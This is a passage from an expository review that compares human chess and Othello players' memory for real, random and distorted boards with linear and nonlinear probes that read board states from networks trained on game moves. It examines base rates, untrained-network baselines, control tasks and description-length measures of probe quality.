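Othello players show a similar pattern. Expert players recalled positions from real games better than nonplayers did, but did no better on random positions. They also learned the moves of a game much faster. The finding on random positions needs the same caution as the early chess studies. Gobet and Simon include Othello among the fields where researchers found this pattern, and say that small samples may explain why experts in these fields seemed to have no advantage on random material.

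*Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) looked for that advantage in a much larger set of studies. It included only experiments that shuffled all of the material and whose novices knew the field at least a little. Experts did better than novices in 49 of the 55 experiments, which had 1,401 participants in total.

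Twenty-eight of the samples, with 903 participants in total, had enough data to calculate a correlation between expertise and recall of random material. The average correlation was 0.41. Studies with weak results are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.29. If the relationship is linear, expertise then accounts for about 8% of the variation in recall.

The correlation was 0.42 for games, 0.36 for computer programming and 0.69 for music. It was 0.30 for sports and 0.24 for a mixed group of other fields, but with only three samples each, neither was statistically significant. Sala and Gobet think the music result was high because the material was not very random. In one set of experiments, people had to remember five notes, each in one of nine places on the stave. This allows far fewer arrangements than 25 pieces on 64 squares, so a familiar pattern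 is more likely to turn up by chance.

They also consider whether people with better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, are more likely to become experts, which would give experts an advantage on any material. They answer that the experts in many of the studies were older than the novices, and working memory gets worse with age. Working memory is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but it could still explain part of it.

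### Following a game without seeing the board

In all the recall experiments described so far, people saw the finished position. A chess network receives only the moves, as did the players in a 1991 experiment by Saariluoma that Gobet describes. Saariluoma dictated games at one piece move every two seconds, and the players had to say where all the pieces stood without looking at a board. Some games were real, some consisted of random legal moves, and some consisted of random moves that could be illegal.

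After 15 moves, masters located the pieces almost perfectly in both the real games and the random legal ones. In the games with illegal moves they got less than 20% right, only slightly better than novices. After 25 moves they were still close to 90% in real games but down to 60% in random legal ones.

If masters simply updated 64 squares in their heads, illegal moves would have been no harder for them than legal ones, since both just move a piece from one square to another. The drop therefore suggests that masters use familiar patterns to keep track of the moves. Saariluoma argues that illegal moves lead away from familiar positions faster than random legal moves do, so masters soon have no chunks left to attach the new information to. If so, a master who fails on strange boards may still be tracking ordinary games properly rather than guessing, by a method that depends on familiar patterns.

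## What each kind of distortion removes

Shuffling a chess position puts the pieces on unusual squares and next to unusual neighbours, and makes the whole position look nothing like a known opening. Any of these changes could be the reason a master can't recall it. Psychologists have therefore tried milder distortions that change only some of these things, and one harsher distortion that also changes which pieces are on the board.

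| Distortion | Pieces on usual squares? | Familiar neighbours? | Usual number of each piece? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid of four games | Yes | Yes, within each quarter | Roughly |
| Top–bottom mirror, colours exchanged | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Left–right mirror | Often not, especially kings | Yes, but reversed | Yes |
| Two quarters swapped | Not in the swapped quarters | Yes, within each quarter | Yes |
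| Shuffled | Only by chance | Only by chance | Yes |
| Fully random | Only by chance | Only by chance | No |

### Moving quarters of the board

The psychologist Pertti Saariluoma cut real chess positions into quarters and swapped two of them. If the lower right quarter trades places with the upper left, a white king on g1 lands on c5 and still has its three pawns in front of it. Gobet and Simon report that players up to expert level saw these boards for five seconds. The players remembered the unmoved quarters well, though not as well as real positions, and remembered the swapped quarters worse than random boards. When Saariluoma moved all four quarters, recall was close to that for random boards.

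This suggests that a familiar group of pieces does little to help a player remember it when it stands in the wrong place. But players may have ignored the swapped quarters, because white pieces deep in Black's territory are easy to notice. That would also explain why recall of those quarters was worse than recall of random boards, since a familiar group on the wrong squares should be no harder to remember than randomly placed pieces.

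Saariluoma's hybrid boards avoid this problem. He took each quarter of the board from a different real game and kept it in its original place, so white and black pieces were where one would expect them. Some of these boards break the rules of chess. A board could have one white king on g1 from the first game and another on c1 from the second. Players still recalled hybrids about as well as real positions.

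Players evidently don't need a position to make sense as a whole. However, hybrid boards, which combine parts of four games, can't show whether players remember the pieces or fill them in from habit. If the four games are at the same stage, each piece appears on each square as often as in real games, so someone guessing from those frequencies would score the same on hybrids as on real boards, even though a hybrid can be impossible under the rules.

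### Mirror images

Gobet and Simon also used the opposite kind of distortion, which moves the pieces but keeps the relations between them. They showed three kinds of mirror image to the same 25 players whose recall of shuffled boards appears in the previous section. A top–bottom mirror exchanges the two sides and their colours, so a white king on g1 becomes a black king on g8. A left–right mirror moves the white king from g1 to b1. The third kind combines the two. All three preserve which pieces attack and defend each other and, unless a player can still castle, which side stands better.

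The mirrors differ in how much they disturb base rates. In 10,500 recent games, Gobet and Simon found that 82% of white kings and 85% of black kings were on the three right-hand files (f, g and h) after 20 moves. A top–bottom mirror keeps these kings on the same files, but a left–right mirror moves them to the three left-hand files, where only about 8% of kings stand in real games.

Players' recall of top–bottom mirrored boards did not differ reliably from their recall of real boards, and left–right mirrors were about as hard to recall as double mirrors. The table therefore combines each pair and gives the share of pieces that players placed correctly.

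| Players | Real boards and top–bottom mirrors | Left–right and double mirrors | Drop in points | Drop as a share of the first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3% | 62.9% | 14.4 | 19% |
| Experts | 49.7% | 38.6% | 11.1 | 22% |
| Class A | 34.5% | 27.5% | 7.0 | 20% |

The drop in percentage points grows with skill, as Gobet and Simon had predicted on the theory that stronger players know more patterns tied to particular squares. But the drop is about a fifth of the original score for every group, so the results would look much the same if left–right mirrored positions were a fifth harder for everyone.

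Masters still recalled 62.9% of the pieces on left–right mirrored boards, where most kings were on the wrong side. As on shuffled boards, they mostly left out pieces they couldn't remember instead of placing them from habit. Omissions rose from 2.0 on real boards to 6.0 on mirrored ones, while wrong placements rose only from 3.9 to 4.7.

The experiment also tested the psychologist Dennis Holding's idea that players might store patterns in a general form such as "a pawn defends a bishop", without the squares. The extreme version of this idea predicts equal recall for all the mirrors. The results count against that version, but Gobet and Simon accept that players may store some patterns with squares and others without. Squares matter in chess because the same group of pieces can play a different role elsewhere on the board. A knight on c3 controls eight squares, but if the whole group moves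 two squares left, the knight is on a3 and controls only four.

### A program that knows only patterns

CHREST is a computer program that Gobet and Simon used to simulate chess memory. It learns by scanning positions from master games. At each step it looks at one square and takes in the pieces up to two squares away. It then runs them through a branching series of tests, such as whether there is a white pawn on g2, until it reaches a stored pattern. If that pattern is incomplete, the program adds a detail to it, and if the pattern conflicts with the board, the program adds a new branch. Each pattern records which squares its pieces are on. A typical one is a white king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, and a knight on f3.

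Gobet and Simon trained a simplified version of the program on several thousand grandmaster positions and tested it as its library grew to 70,000 patterns. The test used 50 new positions, each in its real form and in the three mirrored forms. The program looked at 20 random squares per board, roughly what a person manages in five seconds. A piece counted as recalled if it appeared on the right square in at least one recognised pattern, and wrong pieces were not penalised.

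Averaged over all library sizes, the program recalled 65.4% of real boards, 63.2% of top–bottom mirrors, 53.3% of left–right mirrors and 52.5% of double mirrors. Left–right reflection lowered its recall by 11.4 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the human players. The program has no general ideas about attack and defence, but it can still recall mirrored boards because some of its patterns, such as two neighbouring white pawns on the second rank, occur on both sides of the board. The players' fairly good recall of mirrored boards therefore doesn't prove that they had general ideas.

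The program also recalled something from random boards, and its score there rose with the size of its library, up to 23.4%. Small patterns turn up by chance. If a shuffled board has six white pawns, the probability that two of them stand on g2 and h2 is

(6/64) × (5/63) ≈ 0.0074

or about one board in 134. A library with 200 patterns that are each this likely would find an average of 1.5 of them per board. Large patterns are a different matter. With one white king and one white knight on the board, the five-piece castled pattern above would appear on about one shuffled board in 7.6 million. A larger library helps on random boards mainly because it has more small patterns.

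Gobet (1998), in *Memory for the Meaningless*, recalls that this rise was "a matter of serious concern", because textbooks reported that skill makes no difference on random boards. This concern led him and Simon to collect the 13 experiments covered in the previous section, which showed that skilled players have the same small advantage. He also tested a version of CHREST that could hold only a few patterns in short-term memory. With room for four, it recalled 10.5% of random boards with a library of 1,000 patterns, 15.6% with 10,000 and 20.3% with 100,000. Class A players, experts and masters scored 11.7%, 17.0% and 23.7% with views of up to ten seconds. Gobet matched library sizes to classes of player only loosely, so the rising trend is better evidence than the closeness of the individual numbers.

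Scoring well above chance on random boards therefore rules out a base-rate guesser, which ignores the present position, but not a system that uses patterns learned from past games to read that position. CHREST, for example, has learned only from real games and relies on those patterns to recall anything, but it still looks at the board and reports a pattern when it finds a match.

### Templates and their default values

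The full version of CHREST is based on template theory, which Gobet and Simon developed because the original chunk theory couldn't explain how masters store new information so quickly. In template theory, a chunk that a player meets very often grows into a *template*, which has a fixed core of about a dozen pieces, typically from a common opening, and slots that the player can fill with details of the present position. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, but learning a template may take hours, so masters have thousands of templates and weaker players have few.

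Slots can have default values, which the player corrects after looking at the board. A default is a prior inside the memory of the present position, and it becomes an error if the player doesn't correct it in time. Gobet and Simon use this to explain why experts put more pieces on wrong squares than masters or class A players. They suggest that class A players recognise few templates, masters have enough slots to correct the mistakes, and experts recognise templates but can't correct all the mistakes. This explanation came after the results, so it still needs a separate test.

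Templates are almost no help on random boards, where nothing matches their large cores. Players also seem not to need templates on hybrid boards, which they recalled well even though no single opening fitted the whole position.

### Drawing the pieces at random too

Vicente and Wang (1998) proposed a different theory, the constraint attunement hypothesis. A constraint is any regularity that matters for the purpose of the activity. For chess, they list five levels: the board and its pieces, the paths that pieces can take, tactics, strategy, and the purpose of winning. An expert who sees that White is attacking on one side of the board can expect certain tactics, which make some piece placements more likely than others. The theory predicts that the expert's advantage can be larger when the material has more of these regularities, provided the expert pays attention to them, and that there should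 be no advantage when it has none.

Vicente and Wang also noticed that shuffled boards aren't completely random, because each keeps the pieces from the master game it came from, usually one king and about six pawns on each side. Experts might know these numbers better than weaker players and use them. Vicente and Wang therefore predicted that the experts' advantage would vanish if the pieces were also drawn at random. CHREST predicts that a small advantage would remain, because some patterns still turn up by chance.

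How much could piece counts help? In 10,000 master games, Gobet and Waters found an average of 24.7 pieces on the board after 20 moves, about half of them pawns. Someone who knows that a square is occupied and guesses "white pawn" is right about a quarter of the time. If all twelve kinds of piece are equally likely, the guess is right one time in twelve. In the bits used earlier, the uncertainty about which piece stands on an occupied square is

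log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits

on a fully random board and about 3.12 bits with the piece frequencies of master games. The saving is just under half a bit per piece. Remembering which of the 64 squares a piece is on takes up to six bits, and piece counts don't help with that. If memory held a fixed number of bits, perfect knowledge of the counts would raise recall from 15% to about 16%. People remember familiar units rather than bits, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that piece counts can't explain much of the experts' advantage on shuffled boards.

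Gobet and Waters ran the test with 36 players, from weak club players to grandmasters. To make a fully random board, a program repeatedly chose an empty square at random and placed one of the twelve kinds of piece there, each with equal probability, until the board had about 25 pieces. One board had five white queens. Players saw each board for five seconds.

| Players | Real boards | Shuffled boards | Fully random boards |
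|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (7) | 83.7% | 18.3% | 14.8% |
| Masters and experts (12) | 61.3% | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Class A and B (10) | 55.1% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Class C and D (7) | 40.1% | 12.3% | 12.0% |

Stronger players recalled more of both the fully random boards (a correlation of 0.34 between rating and recall) and the shuffled boards (0.36). On the British rating scale, about 100 points separate an average club player from a grandmaster. After adjusting for age and for scores on a visual memory test, a 100-point higher rating was associated with 5.2 percentage points more recall on fully random boards, or a little over one piece. The increase was 5.9 percentage points on shuffled boards and 35 on real ones.

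The evidence that stronger players recall fully random boards better is reasonable but not overwhelming. In the raw averages, grandmasters did slightly worse than the group below them. Better players in this sample tended to be older, and older players recalled less, so adjusting for age made the effect of skill clearer. Gobet and Waters used a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction, but a two-tailed test of the same correlation would give a p-value of about 0.04, still below the usual threshold. They also checked whether better visual memory, motivation, mouse skill or guessing explained the result, and none did. But they admit that masters might just identify pieces faster.

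So the specific prediction of no advantage failed, but the results supported the more general claim that experts gain more when the material has more regularities. Gobet and Waters also tested boards with one third or two thirds of the pieces randomised, and the experts' advantage shrank in the order that Vicente and Wang's theory predicts. But the differences between shuffled boards, fully random boards and boards with two thirds randomised were too small to establish with 36 players.

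CHREST also overestimated recall on the partly random boards. When two thirds of the pieces stayed where they were in the real game, CHREST predicted that grandmasters would recall 53% of the board, but they recalled only 28.1%. They would have reached about 56% if they had recalled the unmoved pieces as well as they recall real positions. Some players said they concentrated on one small area of strange-looking boards, such as a single row. When Gobet and Waters limited CHREST to looking at two rows, its scores came closer to the players' scores. A distortion can therefore lower recall by changing what people try to do, as well as by removing patterns they know.

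The two sides also disagree about what a theory of memory should do. Vicente and Wang describe which regularities experts can use and leave out the mental steps. Simon and Gobet object that such a theory can't explain why masters find shuffled boards hard to recall after a short view and easier after a long one. They also argue that "random" had always meant rearranging the pieces of a real game, much as a shuffled pack still has four aces. Vicente and Wang had complained that theories like template theory couldn't explain expert memory in chess, since nobody learns chess to recall positions. Simon and Gobet answer that players learn patterns to choose moves, and that the same patterns help with recall.

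Gobet helped develop template theory, so he was testing a rival to his own theory. But Vicente and Wang had proposed the experiment and published their prediction beforehand, so it was a fair test of that prediction.

### Dictated positions

A player who sees a board can take in several pieces at a glance. In 1989, Saariluoma prevented this by reading positions aloud one piece at a time, such as "white king on g1". At two seconds per piece, a board of 25 pieces took 50 seconds. Gobet (2000), in *Long-Term Working Memory*, estimated the results from Saariluoma's graphs. In two experiments, skilled players recalled 91% and 82% of real positions, and 62% and 57% of random ones. The extra time helped greatly with random boards, but a large gap remained. When players heard four positions in a row, they recalled about 60% of each real position and about 10% of each random one.

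These results bear on Ericsson and Kintsch's (1995) suggestion that chess experts have a mental board with 64 places and can store each piece directly in its place, whether or not it belongs to a familiar pattern. Of the theories about human memory, this is the closest to what a separate probe for each square tests for in a network. A perfect mental board would hold random positions as accurately as real ones.

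Gobet turned the theory into a program. Each time a piece was announced, the program stored it in its square with a certain probability, and could also link it to patterns already in memory. When storage always succeeded, the program recalled all real and random boards perfectly. Matching human scores on random boards required a probability of 40% or lower. Players may therefore have something like a mental board, but an unreliable one that works much better when familiar patterns support it. Gobet had to fill in many details that Ericsson and Kintsch had left open, so another version of their theory might do better. Delaney (2018) reviewed their theory and template theory, found shortcomings in both, and called for models of Ericsson and Kintsch's theory that make definite predictions.

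### Why following moves differs from a glance

In Saariluoma's 1991 experiment, described in the previous section, players heard a game's moves instead of being given a position. Masters could locate almost every piece after 15 moves of a random legal game, whereas the grandmasters in Gobet and Waters' experiment recalled only 18.3% of a shuffled board. Novices did worse than masters in both real and random legal games. Simon and Gobet mention that Chase and Simon also found stronger players to be much better at recalling random sequences of legal moves.

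Part of the difference is time, since fifteen moves at two seconds each take at least half a minute, six times as long as the usual five-second view. A listener also starts from a position that every player knows by heart and only has to remember what changed, while someone who glances at a shuffled board has no familiar starting point. *Blindfold Chess* quotes the grandmaster Reuben Fine, who often played without seeing the board, as saying that large parts of the mental picture stay the same for long periods of a game.

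A legal move also gives information about squares it doesn't name. If a bishop goes from f1 to b5, then e2, d3 and c4 must be empty. A player who has lost track of one of those squares can use this to correct the mistake. An illegal move doesn't provide this information, because the bishop may have passed through other pieces.

The masters' poor recall of games with illegal moves may therefore have two causes. Saariluoma attributed it to the loss of familiar patterns, but illegal moves also remove the information that legality provides, and his experiment changed both at once. Lack of time to move the pieces mentally is probably not a cause. Players had two seconds per move, and CHREST assumes that moving a piece mentally takes about an eighth of a second, which the experimental data in *Mental Imagery and Chunks* support.

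Campitelli and Gobet, in *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, review a 1997 study in which Saariluoma and Virpi Kalakoski showed moves on a screen with dots in place of the pieces. This had little effect on either masters or weaker players. A dot shows where a piece went but not what it is, much like the notation that Toshniwal and colleagues used for their chess networks, so the players had to know what had been on the starting square or work it out from how the dot moved. Transposing the two halves of the board, however, made the task much harder. People seem to rely on patterns in their usual places even when they follow a game move by move.

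In five experiments in *Apperception and imagery in blindfold chess* (1998), players recalled the areas that mattered for play much better than those that didn't. The correction for guessing assumes that a reader tracks typical and atypical squares at the same rate. If a misplaced king matters more than an unmoved pawn, human players may track the king's atypical square better than the pawn's typical one.

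### Errors from failing to update

Campitelli and Gobet ran two experiments. In the first, eight masters and eight class A players followed two games at once, switching between them every ten moves (counting each side's move separately). The screen showed only the current move, either on an empty board or on a board with irrelevant pieces that never changed. The players reconstructed each position after 10, 30 and 50 moves, and the irrelevant pieces made no difference.

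After ten moves, masters and class A players did about equally well. Masters were ahead by move 30 and further ahead by move 50. At the end, masters could correctly repeat 86.4% of the moves and class A players 41.1%. General ability is unlikely to explain such gaps. Campitelli, Gobet and colleagues, in *Integration of perceptual input and visual imagery in chess players*, found no difference between skilled and unskilled players on control tasks unrelated to chess.

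The tie after ten moves is weak evidence about tracking because the board had changed so little. All 32 pieces were still there, and at most 12 could have moved, even if both sides had castled. Someone who ignored the moves and set up the starting position would have placed at least 20 of the 32 pieces correctly, or 63%. That guess becomes less accurate as the game goes on. The players' own wrong placements rose from 1.7% after ten moves to 15.5% after 30 and 30.0% after 50.

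The second experiment tested eight masters and eight experts. This time the irrelevant pieces changed during the game, and this did make recall worse. Campitelli and Gobet sorted the wrong placements by possible source. A misplaced piece could have come from the other game, from the irrelevant position on the screen, or from a wrong inference about its square. The most common error was placing a piece on a square it had occupied earlier in the same game. The player had followed the piece to that square but had not updated its position when it moved again.

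A player who guesses from base rates makes a different kind of mistake, putting pieces where they usually stand. If a player leaves a rook on a1 after it has moved, the player may have missed the move or guessed from habit. But if the white queen goes to h5 and later leaves, and the player still puts it on h5, the player must have followed the game at least until the queen arrived, because queens rarely stand there. A wrong answer can be evidence of tracking if it was right a few moves earlier and was never the most likely guess.

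## Probe accuracy on ordinary games, and what the probe itself contributes

Three papers published between 2022 and 2024 reported probes that read almost the whole board from networks trained only on moves. Each paper tested its probes on the kind of games its network had learned from, where base rates help most. The correction for guessing can show how much of a score base rates explain, but only if those rates have been measured.

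### The first Othello probes

Li and colleagues gave Othello-GPT eight layers with 512 activations each. Its input has only 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time when it was trained on random legal games. The error rate was 5.17% for the championship version, trained on only about 112,000 games, and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the low error rate.

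They trained linear and nonlinear probes to label each square black, white or empty from the model's activations. A linear probe takes weighted sums of the activations. A nonlinear probe also replaces the negative sums with zero and then takes weighted sums of the results, so it can respond to combinations of activations. The table gives the share of squares that each probe labeled correctly at its best layer.

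| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on championship games | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

For comparison, Li and colleagues say that a probe that always answers "empty" is right 52.95% of the time. That figure is probably its error rate, because about 47% of squares are empty on average over a full game, and random games nearly always run to full length (Garg's 1,000 random games had about 59 next moves per game to predict). The paper doesn't report the more useful baseline of guessing each square's most common content at each move.

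Nanda and colleagues later reported the missing base rate for random games, 61.8%, which means the probe's 98.3% accuracy corresponds to a tracked share of 96%. The base rate for championship games is unknown. If it were also 61.8%, the tracked share would be 75%. But championship players follow known openings, so their boards are probably more predictable, and a base rate of 75% would lower the tracked share to 62%.

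Li and colleagues split their data by position, so the probe could be trained on one position and tested on a neighbouring one from the same game. This probably made little difference, because Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games and list 98.7% accuracy for the same kind of probe.

Li and colleagues also grouped squares by how long they had held their current content. With medium-sized nonlinear probes, accuracy was highest for squares that had changed some time ago, and lower for those that had changed very recently or very long ago. The lower accuracy just after a change resembles the mistakes of chess players who follow a game without seeing the board and still picture a piece on a square it has left. But accuracy scores can't show whether the probe's wrong answer was the square's previous content.

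### Mine and yours

The linear probes did badly because their labels gave each disc's colour, while Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 when the disc on D5 is that player's and −1 when it is the opponent's. Then +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's turn. To get the colour, a probe has to multiply this number by another that records whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't do that because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

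A linear probe can still tell which squares are empty. If it gets all of these right and tosses a coin for the colour of every disc, it scores

0.47 + 0.53 × 0.5 ≈ 74%

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for black, white and empty reached 75.0%. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, got 75.8% with a network they trained themselves. Both scores are well above the base rate of 61.8%, and the correction gives a tracked share of about 35%. But it is possible to score this high with almost no information about colours. Garg's guesser that uses who first played on each square scores higher, at 80%.

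With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", Nanda and colleagues' linear probes got 90.9% of squares right after the first layer and 99.6% at the best one. They trained the probes on up to 3.5 million games, although about 100,000 were enough, and tested them on 1,000 others. The tracked share is

(99.6 − 61.8) / (100 − 61.8) ≈ 99%

This paper is the only one of the three with a proper baseline that guesses from base rates. It has no baselines that also use past moves, which Garg later added, and it doesn't score atypical squares separately.

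The base rate is also much lower for occupied squares than for empty ones. Garg's guesser, which uses only the square and the move number, gets 62% of all squares right but only about 40% of occupied ones. Even if all the errors made by Nanda and colleagues' probe were on occupied squares, it would still be right on 99.3% of those squares, and the tracked share there would be almost 99%. Base rates therefore explain very little of the probe's accuracy on random Othello games.

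### Chess

Karvonen suspected that Li and colleagues' championship network did worse because it had too few human games to learn from, and used about 120 times as many to train a chess network. The best probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly in a 16-layer network and 99.1% in an 8-layer one. Probes on untrained networks of the same sizes got 74.7% and 75.0%. The paper does not include a baseline that guesses from base rates alone.

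It does give a separate F1 score for each type of piece. F1 is high only if the probe finds most of the pieces of that type and is usually right when it reports one. The scores below are for the 16-layer networks, with the player to move listed before the opponent.

| Content of the square | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| King | 0.997 / 0.983 | 0.644 / 0.667 |
| Queen | 0.998 / 0.986 | 0.570 / 0.576 |
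| Rook | 0.995 / 0.987 | 0.646 / 0.647 |
| Bishop | 0.998 / 0.996 | 0.475 / 0.480 |
| Knight | 0.997 / 0.993 | 0.499 / 0.473 |
| Pawn | 0.994 / 0.997 | 0.631 / 0.602 |
| Empty | 0.997 | 0.818 |

The untrained network's scores are lowest for bishops and knights, which tend to leave their starting squares early, and highest for empty squares. The trained network's probe scores well on every type of piece, so its high average doesn't come from empty squares alone. But the scores don't show which boards the errors are on. If the probe always predicts one square for the opposing king, an F1 of 0.983 means it is wrong on 17 boards out of 1,000. Those 17 could be a random selection, or all the boards where the king is on a very unusual square.

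Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, show how much empty squares can inflate a chess probe's score. They trained networks on several sets of games, including Karvonen's Lichess games, and calculated a second score that leaves out every square the probe correctly calls empty. The results below are for networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next symbol.

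| Games used for the network and the probe | All squares | Without correctly read empty squares |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| 10 million random | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 90.1% | 74.7% |
| 16 million Lichess | 97.0% | 91.8% |

Late in the game, the probes got worse at finding pieces, but their overall accuracy stayed high because most squares were empty by then. Weighting the pieces up to 20 times as heavily in the probes' training helped only a little.

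The probe on the Lichess network got 3.0% of all squares wrong and 8.2% of those left after the easy ones were removed, which implies that about 37% of squares were left. If the same share applies to Karvonen's probe, its accuracy falls from 99.6% on all squares to about 98.9% on those left. That is still very good, and better than Balogh and Jelasity's result. Some of the difference may be because Balogh and Jelasity read the last layer and used one probe for both players' turns, while Karvonen chose the best layer and trained separate probes for White's and Black's turns.

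The next table applies the correction to all three of the founding papers.

| Probe | Accuracy | Base rate | Tracked share | Missing baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, random games | 98.3% | 61.8%, measured later | 96% | Most common content by square and move |
| Li and colleagues, championship games | 90.6% | Unknown | 75% if the base rate is 61.8%, 62% if it is 75% | Most common content by square and move |
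| Nanda and colleagues, random games | 99.6% | 61.8% | 99% | Guessers that use past moves |
| Karvonen, human games | 99.6% | Unknown | 98% if the base rate is 80%, 60% if it is 99% | Any base-rate guesser |

The evidence is therefore strongest for random Othello games and weakest for human chess games, where habits are strongest and none of these papers measured them.

### What an untrained network measures

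The 75% from Karvonen's untrained networks may be higher than the missing base rate, because an untrained network still receives the moves. It turns each move into a list of random numbers, and its layers mix these lists without necessarily erasing them. A probe can learn which numbers indicate that someone has played on D3, for example, which is information a base-rate guesser doesn't have.

A probe on an untrained network can also score lower than the guesser, because the guesser knows the move number exactly, while the probe has to extract it from a random mixture. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, probes on the untrained network scored between 34% and 37%, far below the guesser's 61.8%. In Li and colleagues' experiment, they scored between 71% and 75%, close to the 74% for someone who knows which squares are empty and tosses a coin for the rest. This gap is surprising because the two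 papers used the same game and the same network design. Nanda and colleagues' scores are close to the one in three expected from picking among three labels at random, and lower than the 47% for always answering "empty", so their probe may have trained badly on the untrained network.

The choice of baseline matters most for middling scores. If a probe gets 75% of Othello squares right, the corrected tracked share is 35% with the real base rate as the baseline, and 62% with an untrained network's 35% accuracy as the baseline. At 99.6% accuracy, both baselines give about 99%.

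Untrained networks are more useful for finding out what a probe can do by itself. If Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe could work out all the flips from a record of the moves, it should have done so with the untrained network too. But it was only about one percentage point better than the linear probe on the untrained network, compared with almost 19 points on the network trained on random games. Most of the computation of the flips therefore seems to happen in the trained network. This isn't conclusive, because training might also arrange the record of moves so that the probe can work out the flips more easily.

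Hazineh and colleagues' smallest networks make it hard to rule out that the probe is working out the board itself. A probe on a single-layer network identified about 91% of squares correctly, roughly the same as a probe on the first layer of a larger network. But when the researchers changed the encoded board, the single-layer network's move predictions didn't change accordingly. Parts of this network collect the past moves of one player or the other. A probe could take a weighted sum of these and estimate who owns a square from who has played around it, so the network might be supplying only the past moves.

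### Whose prior is it?

A probe can learn base rates from its own training games, even if it can read little more than the move number from the network's activations. Its correct answers can then make the network seem to track the board better than it does. Karvonen's 10,000 training games are enough to estimate a frequency of 80% to within about one percentage point.

The opposite mistake is also possible. On an unusual board, the network may represent the state correctly but in a form the probe wasn't trained on, so the probe gives a wrong answer. Someone who sees only the score would conclude that the network had lost track of the game.

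A probe can also recover the board accurately when that board has little effect on the network's choice of moves. Balogh and Jelasity had an opponent choose legal moves that made the probe's board as wrong as possible, hoping to lead the network into illegal moves. About 81% of the illegal moves the Lichess network then made were also illegal on the probe's board, so that board was accurate enough to rule them out. When they trained the network and the probe together, the probe's accuracy rose to almost 100%, but the network was about as easy to lead into illegal moves as before.

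### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the network. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category that stayed the same in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these categories in training, so the probe has to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

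| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is hardly better than the linear one at the real task, but much better at memorising random labels, so its high score on the real task is weaker evidence about the network. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

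For a board game, a control task could assign each possible last move a random content for g1. Whether this control corrects for the base rate depends on how the labels are drawn. Suppose g1 holds its usual content in 95% of games. If all 13 possible contents are equally likely in the control, a probe that always predicts the usual content scores 95% on the real task and about 8% on the control, so it looks highly selective even though it tracks nothing. If the random labels follow the real frequencies, the same probe scores about 95% on both tasks and its selectivity is close to zero.

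*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit board games better. Its probes take a state from a given point in a language model's reasoning and predict whether patching, which means copying the state's activations into another run, will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early points, so a probe could do well by detecting only how early the state is, much as a chess probe could rely on the move number. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same point. All 50 main probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

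A chess version would take the positions after 20 moves and shuffle the true contents of g1 among the games. The labels would still have the white king on g1 just as often, but they would no longer match their games. A probe trained on these labels can't do better on new games than the base-rate guesser. Its score would show how well this probe can predict g1 from the move number alone using these activations, which an untrained network can't show. Shuffling only among games with the same opening would also account for the habits of that opening.

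Control tasks are still a standard check, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as one, but they have weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is too unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A pure memoriser is the best possible solution to it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look the least selective of those compared, although other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The network's activations already record which word it is reading, so success on the control task isn't entirely due to the probe. The same is true of a chess control based on the last move.

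### Counting the effort

Another approach is to measure how hard it was for the probe to reach its score. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people who both have the network's activations, but only one has the true labels. That person wants to send the labels to the other in as few bits as possible. A probe helps because a label to which it assigns high probability takes few bits to send, so better predictions make the message shorter.

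In the simpler of their two methods, the sender starts with a small block of labels and no probe. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

code length = *t* × log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block)

where *t* is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible labels, and *p* is the probability that the current probe gives to the true labels of the next block. A probe that needs many examples makes poor predictions for the early blocks, so its code is longer even if it ends up just as accurate.

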